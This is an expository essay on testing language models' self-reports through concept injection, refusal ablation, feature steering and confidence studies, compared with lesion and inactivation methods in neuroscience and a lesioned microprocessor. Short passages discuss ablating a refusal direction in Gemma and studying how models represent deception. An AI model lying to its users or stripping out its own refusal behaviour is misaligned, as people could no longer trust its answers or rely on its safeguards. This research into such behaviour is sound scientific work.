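Checking a self-report requires knowing the right answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, arranged this with a form of steering called concept injection. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced the work in October 2025 on a page titled *Signs of introspection in large language models*. The main experiment runs as follows:

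1. Record the model's activation just before it replies to "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activation for other words. The result, v, represents bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. On some trials, replace the activation h in one layer with h + αv, from just before the question to the end of the reply. The number α sets the strength.
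4. On the other trials, ask the same question and add nothing.

A trial counts as a success only if the model gives a coherent reply, says yes and names the concept. It must say yes before it mentions the concept. Otherwise, the steering might make it mention the concept first, and it could then infer the injection from its own words.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (both 2025) succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released versions never claimed to detect one, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

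A "yes" is much more informative than a "no". Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and a model answers "yes" in 20% of those trials and never in the others. A "yes" then means there was an injection, but after a "no" the probability of an injection is still 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 44%.

Lindsey also tested simpler explanations. Injection did not make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. The model might also say yes only because that lets it talk about the concept, so another prompt let it name any concept after answering no. It still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials. Random vectors had an effect only at greater strength, and even then the model reported only 9 of 100. When the prompt asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested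 any awareness of the concept.

### False alarms in an altered network

The false-positive rate of zero comes from the original network, while the detection rate comes from the altered one. A fairer comparison keeps the injection but asks a question whose answer is known to be no. Lindsey did this, but with questions very different from the one about injected thoughts.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) made closer comparisons using two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injected thought when there was none. But at many layers, injection made the models say yes as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought as when asked about themselves. Even at a layer where the two questions gave clearly different results, Qwen under strong injection said yes 29% of the time when asked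 whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than for the question about its own injected thoughts, so a general tendency to say yes explains only part of the effect at that layer.

Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it. When a model names the right concept, it may do so only because steering makes it likely to mention that concept.

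Other designs avoid some of these problems. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injects a concept at one of ten labelled positions and asks the model which one, so a tendency to say yes does not improve its score. *Latent Introspection* (2026) removes the steering before asking the question, so only the values the network stored while reading the earlier text remain altered. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access such values, the model identified 39.9% of injections, with 0.8% false positives. Without a document, injection had a negligible effect. With a poetic document, the probability of a yes was 47% even without any injection. The prompt can therefore change the measurement as much as the injection does.

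An injected state is also unnatural. A representation of bread normally arises from text about bread, along with everything else the text evokes. Injection adds it to a conversation that hasn't led up to it, which, as Lindsey acknowledges, never happens in training. This doesn't undermine the claim that a network can respond to an anomaly, since testing that claim requires one, but it weakens any inference to reports about ordinary states. If detection depends on the anomaly and not on the concept, the mechanism may have nothing to detect when processing is normal.

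In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. It was more likely to claim the word was intended if "bread" had been injected into its activations *before* the word appeared, but not if it was injected afterwards. This suggests that the original network uses its earlier activations to answer such questions, though the evidence comes from an artificial state.

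### Removing refusal

Companies train chat models to refuse some requests, and the same training may teach them to deny having thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests whether this training hides an ability to detect injections. When the researchers ablated a direction associated with refusal in Gemma3-27B, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

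A lower threshold for outputting yes could explain both increases. Suppose the network has an internal signal of how unusual its state is, and outputs yes when the signal exceeds a threshold. If the signal is normally distributed with the same spread in both kinds of trial, a detection rate of 63.8% and a false-positive rate of 7.3% mean that injection raises it by about 1.8 standard deviations. If the signal stayed the same but the threshold were high enough to reduce detection to the original network's 10.8%, false positives would occur about once in 850 trials, which an experiment could easily record as 0%. On this account, the original network already had the signal, and ablating refusal only made it more likely to output yes, but other explanations could fit the same four rates.

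This calculation is possible because the researchers knew which trials contained an injection. Questions about experience have no such answer key.

### Suppressing deception and asking about experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, steered Llama 3.3 70B along sparse autoencoder features associated with deception and role-play. They first told the model to focus on its own focus and keep feeding its output back into its input, then asked it to answer honestly whether it was subjectively conscious at that moment. On each trial they suppressed or amplified two to four of the features together. The answer was yes in 96% of the 50 trials with suppression and 16% of the 50 with amplification.

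One interpretation is that chat training had taught the model to deny experience, and suppressing the features removed the denial. Berg and colleagues favour something like this, and suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies experience. They argue that if its claims to have experience were role-play, amplifying role-play should have made those claims more common. They also tested the steered model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, which they take as a sign that the features concern honesty in general. But both scores come from altered networks, so the gap alone does not show whether suppression made the model more truthful than the original or amplification made it less so.

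On the other reading, the intervention creates the model's claim to have experience. Human writing is full of first-person descriptions of experience, so a prompt about self-observation makes such a description a likely continuation, and the steering makes a yes more likely still. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model could imitate these descriptions without representing the imitation as role-play, in which case suppressing role-play features would not stop it.

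In Berg and colleagues' control tests, the model never claimed experience without the self-referential prompt, even with the role-play features suppressed. They use this to argue that suppression does not just switch off what the model learned in chat training. But if its usual denials were role-play, suppressing role-play should have removed them under the control prompts too. The result also shows that suppression cannot produce the claim without the prompt.

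The following tests could help to separate the readings.

| Test | Expected if suppression removes a trained denial | Expected if suppression creates the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same prompt to a version never trained to deny experience | Frequent claims without steering | Few claims without steering |
| Apply the same steering and ask about things known to be false, such as having hands | The model still says no | False claims increase too |
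| Suppress unrelated features by a similar amount | Little change | Claims may increase as well |
| Train a copy to deny a known fact about itself, then suppress the features | The true answer returns | The denial remains, or false answers appear too |

Berg and colleagues agree that base models are needed to settle the question. But a base model's claims would not be reliable either. The base version of Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injected thought in 42.3% of trials where none was injected, about as often as when one was. Berg and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which models with 52 billion weights, including a base model, agreed with the statement "I have phenomenal consciousness" 90 to 95% of the time. A network trained to continue human text would presumably agree whether or not it was conscious.

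Even clear evidence that a model was trained to deny having experience would not show whether it has experience. Lindsey requires a self-report to be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state it describes changed. Researchers can test this for reports of an injected concept because they control the concept. To test it for reports of experience, they would first need to know which internal state to change.

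### Training a model to report on itself

Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, propose making a model's self-reports more reliable by training it on many questions about itself with known answers, while avoiding training that rewards particular answers about experience. They hope the model would develop something like introspection that extends to questions whose answers nobody knows. *Looking Inward* (2024) adds that such answers should count only if they come from knowledge of internal states and not from what the training data imply.

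The usual test compares a model trained to predict its own behaviour with a second model trained on the same data about the first. If the first does better, it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. The results conflict:

- In *Looking Inward*, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did.
- *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports the same advantage for explaining a model's features, the results of activation patching and the effect of removing parts of the input.
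- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that models' explanations of their own answers help to predict their behaviour more than explanations by other models do.
- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.
- *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2026 experiment by Song and colleagues in which models judged their own sampling temperature, a setting for how random their word choices are, no better than other models' temperatures.

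A model can report accurately on itself without introspecting. In earlier work that Lindsey discusses, Song and colleagues found that models best predict models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* also found that explanations were better when the explaining model was more similar to the one being explained. A fine-tuned copy may therefore be good for studying its original simply because the two share most of their representations.

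### Does the training reveal an ability or install one?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes training a single bias vector, which adds the same numbers to a chat model's activations on every input. After training, the model detected injected concepts that had been left out of the training 75 percentage points more often, with no increase in false positives. Because the vector is the same on every input, it cannot distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one, or carry information about the injected concept. The weights that make the distinction must already have been in the chat model, so this training revealed an existing ability.

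Earlier training had apparently produced this ability. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B released versions from each stage of its training. The base model and the version fine-tuned on example replies could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. The ability appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two replies. The researchers then repeated this stage with 5,000 pairs of replies. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-positive rate.

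| Further training of the version fine-tuned on example replies | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| DPO on preferred and rejected replies | +14.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

No particular subject matter was necessary in the training data, so the models probably did not learn the ability from examples of introspection. The ability was latent in the chat model and apparently absent from the base model, so whether training "reveals" or "installs" it depends on which of the two we call the original.

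Self-reports are harder to interpret when a model has been trained directly to produce them. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trains models on reply templates that include "I detect an injected thought about" followed by the concept. After such training, only the model's accuracy on new cases counts as evidence, not its wording. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) uses a more demanding test. It trains small models to say which of ten sentences received an injected vector, then asks them to compare the strengths of injections, which they were not trained to do. Memorised answers to the first task would not easily explain success on the second.

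However, transfer alone cannot settle the question, because training could also install a general skill. Transfer also does not establish privileged access. In *Would this change your answer?*, training improved predictions even on prompts from a different source, but gave neither model an advantage at predicting itself. It would be more convincing if a self-trained model outperformed a similar outside model on a kind of question not used in training.

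Perez and Long's proposal requires a larger extrapolation, from questions with known answers to questions about experience. They suggest checking whether a model's reports are consistent across contexts and similar models, how confidently and persistently the model maintains them, and whether interpretability evidence supports them. Consistency is the weakest of these checks, since a model trained to repeat a denial would also be consistent. Interpretability could help more, but an intervention used to check a report must not create the state it is meant to test for.

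### Staying near natural activations

Confidence is easier to study because models already report it in ordinary use, and researchers can check it against the accuracy of their answers. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to rate its confidence in that answer on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence only when asked or already has it stored after reading the answer.

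The researchers focused on the newline just after the answer, which comes before the request for a confidence rating, so its activation cannot depend on the request. They subtracted the average activation on 25 low-confidence trials from the average on 25 high-confidence trials. Adding the resulting vector at the newline raised the model's reported confidence, and subtracting the vector lowered it. The effect peaked in layers 21 to 25 at the newline, and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon, where the model gives its rating.

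Steering had no effect at the control position, the token immediately after the newline. Activation patching showed the same contrast between the two positions. After the team corrupted the answer, restoring the original activation at the newline in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% at the control position.

Kumaran and colleagues then measured how far the interventions had moved the activations, using the cosine between the altered and original activations (1 means the same direction) and the ratio of their norms (lengths). For comparison, they calculated both measures for pairs of natural activations from 3,000 trials. The table shows the results for steering in layer 25, with natural ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

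| Position | Steering strength | Cosine | Natural cosine | Norm ratio | Natural norm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newline | 2 | 0.999 | 0.998–1.000 | 0.96–1.04 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Newline | 5 | 0.992–0.994 | 0.998–1.000 | 0.91–1.10 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Control | 2 | 0.998–0.999 | 0.997–1.000 | 0.96–1.04 | 0.90–1.11 |
| Control | 5 | 0.993–0.995 | 0.997–1.000 | 0.91–1.10 | 0.90–1.11 |

For patching and mean ablation, the cosines were 0.999 and the norm ratios ranged from 0.94 to 0.999, all inside the natural ranges. Kumaran and colleagues describe the steered activations as also well within the natural range, but their figures support this only at strength 2. At strength 5, every cosine was below the natural 5th percentile. A cosine of 0.992 is an angle of about 7°, twice the 3.6° for a cosine of 0.998. The main finding does not depend on the stronger setting, because steering also had an effect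 at strengths 1 and 2.

Cosine similarity can also fail to reveal an unnatural change. Two natural activations may differ slightly in thousands of directions, whereas steering puts the whole change into one. The cosine similarity could be the same in both cases even if steering pushed the activation far beyond its natural range along that direction. A better check would compare the steered activation's position along the confidence direction with the positions of activations from the most and least confident natural trials.

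Steering moved the activations about as far at the control position as at the newline, so the size of the disturbance cannot explain why only steering at the newline affected the reported confidence. But later tokens may depend little on the control position, and a hidden pathway that starts at the newline would produce the same difference between the two positions.

The team best addressed the concern about unnatural activations by replacing the whole activation at the newline with one from another trial, matched for question and answer length. Activations from low-confidence trials lowered the reported confidence on high-confidence trials, and the reverse swap raised it on low-confidence trials. Both effects were larger than that of swapping activations between trials with similar confidence. Each inserted activation is natural because the network produced it on an ordinary prompt, but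 combining it with a different question and answer is unnatural.

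## Do objections from brain research apply to neural networks?

Neuroscientists damaged brains to learn how they work long before researchers ablated attention heads in neural networks. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca traced articulate speech to one region of the brain, and *A robust role for motor cortex* credits him with starting the long tradition of matching the location of an injury to the lost ability. Researchers now destroy, silence or stimulate chosen areas in animals and observe what changes. They have found that such experiments can mislead in several ways, only some of which depend on features of living brains that artificial networks lack.

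### Silencing an area and destroying it

A lesion permanently destroys brain tissue, whereas inactivation silences it temporarily, for example with the drug muscimol. Both should impair any behaviour that depends on that tissue. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, describe two cases in which the methods had different effects.

Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that a team led by Bence Ölveczky found one such link by accident. The team had trained rats to press a lever in a certain pattern. After an injection of muscimol into a part of the motor cortex involved in paw movement, the rats could no longer do it, which suggested that the task needed this area. But one injection damaged a rat's motor cortex, and Ölveczky decided to destroy that part with a toxin and compare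 the results. Ten days later the rat pressed the lever correctly, although it had not performed the task since the damage. The same happened with other rats. Making neurons in the motor cortex fire with light (optogenetics) impaired performance, as muscimol had.

The other case concerns Nif, a brain area in zebra finches that connects to neurons crucial to singing. Finches can still sing after researchers destroy Nif, but when the team silenced it with the drug muscimol, the songs lost their structure. According to *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, the sudden loss of one area had disturbed another area downstream, and the behaviour recovered once the downstream area had adjusted its activity.

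An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a downstream neuron fires when its total input exceeds 4. Nif always sends it 3, and another area sends 2 during a note and 0 during a pause. The totals are 5 and 3, so the neuron fires only during notes. If a researcher silences Nif, the totals drop to 2 and 0, and the neuron never fires. But if the neuron's threshold then falls to 1, it fires during notes again. Nif's input was constant, so it carried no information about the song. Neuroscientists call such a role permissive, because other areas need the input to function. An area with an instructive role supplies information that the behaviour depends on.

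Ölveczky's team concluded that the motor cortex had never been involved in the rats' lever pressing, and that muscimol had shut down other circuits as well. They reasoned that a brain cannot switch to a different circuit without practice. This is good evidence against relearning, but it does not exclude an adjustment that needs no practice, as in the example. Saying that the motor cortex was never involved is therefore a stronger claim than saying that lever pressing does not need the information it carries. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, told Scientific American that the disagreement did not surprise him, because the brain operates on several timescales and any one manipulation may show only part of what is happening.

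### Damage far from the target

Diaschisis is the loss of function in areas far from a lesion, which can happen when they no longer receive their usual input. It makes a deficit hard to interpret, because the cause may be the loss of the lesioned area or the failure of another area connected to it.

Silencing one brain area can immediately change activity in others. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* describes an experiment on monkeys that were grasping objects. The researchers silenced the primary motor cortex with muscimol and recorded neurons in the premotor cortex, a neighbouring area involved in movement. Premotor activity changed extensively in both hemispheres as soon as the monkeys' movements became impaired. Anyone who had measured only behaviour would have attributed the whole impairment to the silenced area.

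Silencing some neurons can also make others more active. *Optogenetics reveals paradoxical network stabilizations in hippocampal CA1 and CA3* (Watkins de Jong and colleagues, 2023) reports that inhibiting CA3, part of the hippocampus, with light made some neurons in the next area, CA1, fire more. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues tagged the 6% of the main CA1 neurons that had been active while animals were in a place associated with cocaine. When they silenced these cells, other cells that had been quiet became active, and the animals stopped preferring that place. The change in behaviour may have come as much from the newly active cells as from the silenced ones.

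### Which objections disappear

The objection that the system may have rewired itself or relearned the task does not apply to an ablated network, because its weights stay frozen during the ablation. In an excerpt from *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), Romain Brette points out that the brain has no distinction between fixed parameters and changing variables, since the strengths of its connections also vary. A lesion therefore sets off further changes, and the result depends on when the researcher tests the animal. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, reports that performance often keeps changing long after an inactivation and that the worst impairments come early. An ablated network's result does not depend on when it is tested. Later heads can still compensate within a single run, as they do in self-repair, but this is more like the quiet hippocampal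 cells becoming active than like an animal's recovery.

Researchers can also undo an ablation exactly, so one test cannot affect the next. They can therefore ablate each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in turn and treat the results as tests of the same network. Muscimol wears off, but the injection may leave damage, as it did in one of the rats, and the animal may learn something during the test.

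Running a network on the same input with and without the intervention removes the objection that its behaviour might have varied anyway. A trained rat sometimes fails without any injection, so researchers need many trials to distinguish a deficit from chance. A network varies very little when its words aren't chosen at random, so apart from small rounding differences between computers, any change in the logit difference on a prompt is an effect of the intervention. The result may still not hold for other prompts.

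Researchers can record every unit in a neural network, so they can measure how an ablation in a transformer changes every later head and MLP neuron. The monkey experiment could detect changes only in the neurons it sampled. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, adds that neuroscientists often attribute a puzzling result to an area they did not record or to a change in the animal's state, but nobody can do this with a completely recorded network. Researchers can also hold the later components at their original outputs, as they do when they measure a direct effect. An ordinary ablation still causes the network equivalent of diaschisis, but researchers can account for it when they interpret the result.

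A lesioned rat and its control may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the lesion, because their brains and histories differ. Using identical copies of a neural network avoids this problem, since a fine-tuned copy and its control start with the same weights. But a thousand copies of GPT-2 small are still one network, so the equivalent of studying several animals is to train several networks separately.

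Ablations are also more precise than lesions, and Ivanova and colleagues make the same comparison for causal manipulations in general. Setting one head's output to zero removes all of that head's output and no other head's. Older lesion methods included knife cuts, suction and burning, which could destroy nerve fibres that were only passing through. According to *A robust role for motor cortex*, newer toxins are meant to kill the cell bodies in an area and spare those fibres. A drug can still spread into neighbouring tissue, which exaggerates the deficit, or miss part of the target, which may leave enough tissue for the animal to perform the task.

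### An ablated network never recovers

Frozen weights also have a drawback, because an ablated network cannot adjust as the finches' brains did. The finches' song recovered because a downstream area adjusted to the loss of Nif, and this recovery revealed that Nif's contribution was permissive. An ablated network remains in a state like that of a finch that has just received muscimol. Otchy and colleagues warn about sudden inactivation, so their warning is more relevant to network ablations than to permanent lesions.

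In the example with invented numbers, zero ablation of Nif would stop the downstream neuron from firing and make Nif look essential to the song. Mean ablation would replace Nif's output with its usual value of 3, and the neuron would fire as before. Network researchers can therefore make up for the lost input immediately, while the finch's brain had to adjust itself to do so. This works only if a constant input is enough, and it was not enough in the small network that multiplied two equal values.

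Mean ablation and recovery can also mislead in different ways. If a finch recovers, another area may have taken over the missing function, so Nif could still have been instructive. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* mentions an argument that recovery from a permanent lesion indicates a permissive area, but recovery alone cannot show whether the area was permissive or instructive. A frozen network, unlike the finch, cannot learn to replace a component, so relearning cannot explain why a mean ablation does no harm, though an existing backup could.

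### Unnatural states and shared functions

Some objections apply to brains and networks alike. Stimulating a brain area with light (optogenetics) or electricity can make neurons fire in patterns that would not occur naturally, and the disturbance can spread to other circuits. Ölveczky warns that such an experiment may show that a circuit *can* perform a function without showing that it normally does. Patching or steering a network has the same limitation when it moves activations away from their natural distribution. Neuroscientists can now tune optogenetic stimulation to match the timing, strength and pattern across individual cells of natural activity. This resembles patching in an activation from a real prompt, but that activation can still conflict with the state of the rest of the network.

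Another objection concerns functions that several areas share. Wolff and Ölveczky (2018), in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, review the assumptions behind experiments on circuits in behaving animals, and warn that the results are hard to interpret when a function is distributed over a large network. Eye movements are a good example. Two areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, each have a direct connection to the circuits in the brainstem that move the eyes. *Methods matter* describes what happens when researchers stimulate or destroy them:

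| Intervention | Rapid eye movements |
|---|---|
| Stimulate either area | Occur almost immediately |
| Destroy one area permanently | Impaired for a short time |
| Destroy both areas permanently | Impaired lastingly |

A researcher who lesioned only the frontal eye field and tested the animal long enough afterward might have concluded that the area had nothing to do with eye movements, although stimulating it would have suggested that it did. Removing it together with the area that compensates for its loss reveals its role, just as ablating an attention head together with its backups reveals the head's role. But the researcher has to know which areas to remove together.

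The same example shows why neuroscientists argue over the phrase "necessary and sufficient". Stimulating either area is sufficient to move the eyes, and neither area is necessary for long, but this does not show how much each contributes to an ordinary eye movement. Some neuroscientists have called for dropping the phrase because they think the field misapplies it. Anderson and Sternberg (2019) defend it in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*. For networks, the phrase seems harmless if a paper states the conditions, for example that a head is necessary for a certain score on certain prompts when its output is replaced by its mean.

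### Fine-tuning is closer to learning

An ablation changes only the part of a network that the researcher chose, whereas fine-tuning can change the whole network at once, and its changes become fitted to one another. A lesioned animal usually does something worse, at least at first, while a fine-tuned network usually does its new task better. Comparing a network before and after fine-tuning is therefore like comparing an animal before and after training. Studying the trained animal may teach us a lot about learning, but it doesn't justify assuming that an untrained animal uses the same circuits.

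Fine-tuning a network after deleting part of it brings back the objections that frozen weights had removed. It is like rehabilitation after a lesion, and good performance afterwards does not mean that the old mechanism has returned. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes an example in songbirds. Researchers permanently muted a large fraction of the inhibitory neurons in an area that helps to produce song. The birds sang badly for 30 to 90 days, then recovered a song very similar to the original. But some activity in that area was still abnormal when the birds rested in the dark. Single neurons fired less than before, and a slow rhythm known as alpha remained stronger.

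A recording of the recovered song would not have revealed any of this. Similarly, GPT-2 without LayerNorm predicts ordinary text almost as well as the original, even though its confidence neurons no longer do anything.

### Lesioning a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, that reproduces the state of every wire and all 3,510 transistors. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, using circuits such as adders and registers (small stores for the numbers in use). A method that works should reveal at least some of this organisation.

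The "behaviours" were three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each game. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 (11%) stopped only one or two games.

A researcher who did not know how the processor works might conclude that it contains Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to circuits for simple operations such as addition, and those that one game needs are unlikely to be the same ones that a fourth game would need. For instance, disabling a transistor that carries a digit in addition might affect only a game whose opening instructions happen to include a sum that needs a carry. The lesion result would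 be correct, but it would not show that the transistor's function is specific to that game.

Other methods produced results that looked equally familiar to neuroscientists:

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Relate each transistor's switching to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seem tuned to particular levels of brightness | The five examples shown have no direct connection with pixel brightness |
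| Average the activity within regions | Each region has its own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | In Pitfall, the accumulator does not seem to influence the registers | It does influence them |
| Summarise all activity with a few components | Some components follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | The signals are real, but finding them reveals little about how the processor works |

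The simulated processor has every advantage that a neural network has over a brain. Its wiring is fixed, a researcher can reset it and rerun the same game, every transistor is visible, and a lesion removes exactly one of them. The lesions still did not reveal an adder. Better experimental control is therefore not enough to infer what each part does from what fails when it is removed.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes a similar point with a thought experiment. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out those that cannot display video properly, and finds that they share damage to the video card. She is right that displaying video requires the card, but she has not learned how a computer works.

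Jonas and Kording partly blame the games, arguing that the lesions would have meant more if the processor had performed the same mathematical operation at every step. They used games to imitate experiments on natural behaviour, which engages many abilities at once. Interpretability researchers are better off because they can compare prompts that differ in only one respect, such as the order of two names. The network still has to do everything else a sentence requires, but most of that work is the same for both prompts and cancels out in the comparison.

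### Is a processor too different from a brain?

One reply is that a processor is a poor model of a brain, as SelfAwarePatterns' *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), a post on a personal blog, argues. A processor is general-purpose hardware, and Donkey Kong exists only in the software it runs. Disabling a transistor to study Donkey Kong therefore confuses the two, and the fair test would be to see which general abilities the processor loses, such as addition or comparison. The post argues that much more of a brain's function is built into its tissue, which is why damage to a particular region so often removes a particular ability.

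Brette also rejects the idea that a brain is a programmable computer, because no user can set its connections arbitrarily to make it do a chosen task. Learning changes the connections, but it does so through the brain's own processes. His example is a cat, which cannot program itself to play chess.

Jonas and Kording accept that a processor is not a brain and advise caution about generalising from one to the other. But they see little reason to expect their methods to work better on brains, which also contain many kinds of cells within areas that researchers treat as single modules. The blog's contrast between brains and processors is unfair to them in one respect, because it compares lesions of whole brain regions with lesions of single transistors. Jonas and Kording say that removing a larger piece, such as the entire graphics chip, might well reveal a rough division of labour, but they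 do not think that knowing where a function is located amounts to understanding it.

The objection about layers mostly does not apply to neural networks. A network runs as software on a processor, but researchers ablate the network's attention heads and neurons, not the processor's transistors. A reader of the blog post comments that removing one transistor from a computer that simulates a neural network could affect *every* simulated neuron, so it is more like deleting a gene from all the neurons in a brain than like removing one of them.

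The objection about games still applies, because a language model gets its task from the prompt, much as the Atari got its game from a cartridge. Someone who tested only the task with two names could easily have named the copy-suppression head after the recipient, even though the head also acts on other words. Researchers who name a component after one task risk mistaking a general component for one specific to that task, so they should check what it does on other text.

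### Artificial networks as a testing ground

Lindsay thinks neuroscientists should test their methods on artificial neural networks rather than on a microprocessor. She considers networks better suited because their units, like neurons, combine weighted inputs and work in parallel, and because their organisation comes from training rather than from a designer. A network does not have to work like a brain for this purpose, as long as it meets the method's assumptions.

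Such tests have already weakened a common, long-held assumption in neuroscience that a neuron's selectivity, meaning how strongly it responds to some stimuli over others, is a sign of its importance. Several studies of artificial networks found that selectivity matters much less for performance than this assumption implies, and that strong selectivity can even accompany worse performance. These results count against the assumption as a general rule, but they do not establish that selectivity is equally unimportant in brains.

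Lindsay disagrees with Jonas and Kording about whether someone testing a method should know the right answer in advance. Jonas and Kording chose a processor because its workings are known. Lindsay thinks it is better not to know, since people who know the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing. She would judge a method by whether its explanation predicts the results of new experiments. That requirement is sensible but not sufficient, because two different algorithms passed the same interventional test in the XOR networks. A known answer would expose this kind of error. Researchers can also have a known answer for a neural network if they compile it from a program or plant a pathway in it, although such networks may be less like the ones people want to understand.

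### Levels of explanation

The Donkey Kong mistake can also be described as a confusion of levels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr that distinguishes what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. A cash register, for example, computes sums. Its algorithm might add digits from right to left, carrying when necessary, and its parts might be gears or transistors.

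He et al. apply the scheme to grammar. "This model can complete sentences grammatically" is a claim about what the network computes. "It finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and then chooses the verb" is a claim about the algorithm. "These neurons encode the number of the subject" is a claim about the parts. An ablation tests the claim about the parts. If ablating the neurons makes the network choose wrong verbs, that supports the claim about the neurons, but an algorithm that chose verbs in a different order might be impaired in the same way.

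They use deception as a longer example, and think that what a model computes when it deceives deserves more attention, including what should count as a lie by an AI system. Researchers have mostly asked which circuits produce deceptive answers, and have started to ask how a model represents the truth and the intention to deceive. If researchers disagree about what counts as a lie, they may ablate components and measure different behaviours under the same name. The scheme can show when a paper has tested one kind of claim and reported another, but it provides no evidence for any claim.

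### Two current views

Machine-learning researchers have adopted ablation, stimulation and the study of single neurons from neuroscience. *Trading places*, an essay in the online neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, argues that they will run into the same problems that neuroscientists have. It cites evidence that interventions can lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network, and proofs that the number of interventions needed to explain a circuit completely can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

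The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small alone form 2^144 possible sets, or about 2 × 10^43. But the proofs concern the worst case, and a researcher who already has a hypothesis may need only a few tests. Jonas and Kording similarly say that the right structure for a brain would be fairly easy to test if someone could guess it. Fast experiments on networks should therefore help most in finding good hypotheses.

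Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, is more hopeful. Her model organisms are language models that neuroscientists study much as they would a mouse or a fruit fly, rather than networks with a planted trait. They are complex systems that nobody built to test a theory of the brain. She describes a puzzle from her own research, in which models trained only on text could predict activity in brain areas that process the sounds of speech. Longer written words tend to have more sounds, so the models might have been relying on word length. When her team removed information about word length from a model, it could no longer predict that activity.

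This is a good use of an altered network, because the team wanted to know why the original model's predictions succeeded and changed only the information they suspected was responsible. As with any erasure, the evidence is convincing only to the extent that the team removed word length and little else.

Toneva also proposes "brain-tuning", or fine-tuning a model on recordings of people's brain activity as they listen to stories or watch films. Tuned models predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories, and she reports that they rely on more than word length. She suggests analyzing the tuned models to find new hypotheses about the auditory cortex. Brain-tuning changes the model before anyone examines it, but this matters less than usual because she wants to explain the human brain, not the original model. Neuroscientists would still have to test the hypotheses on people's brains.
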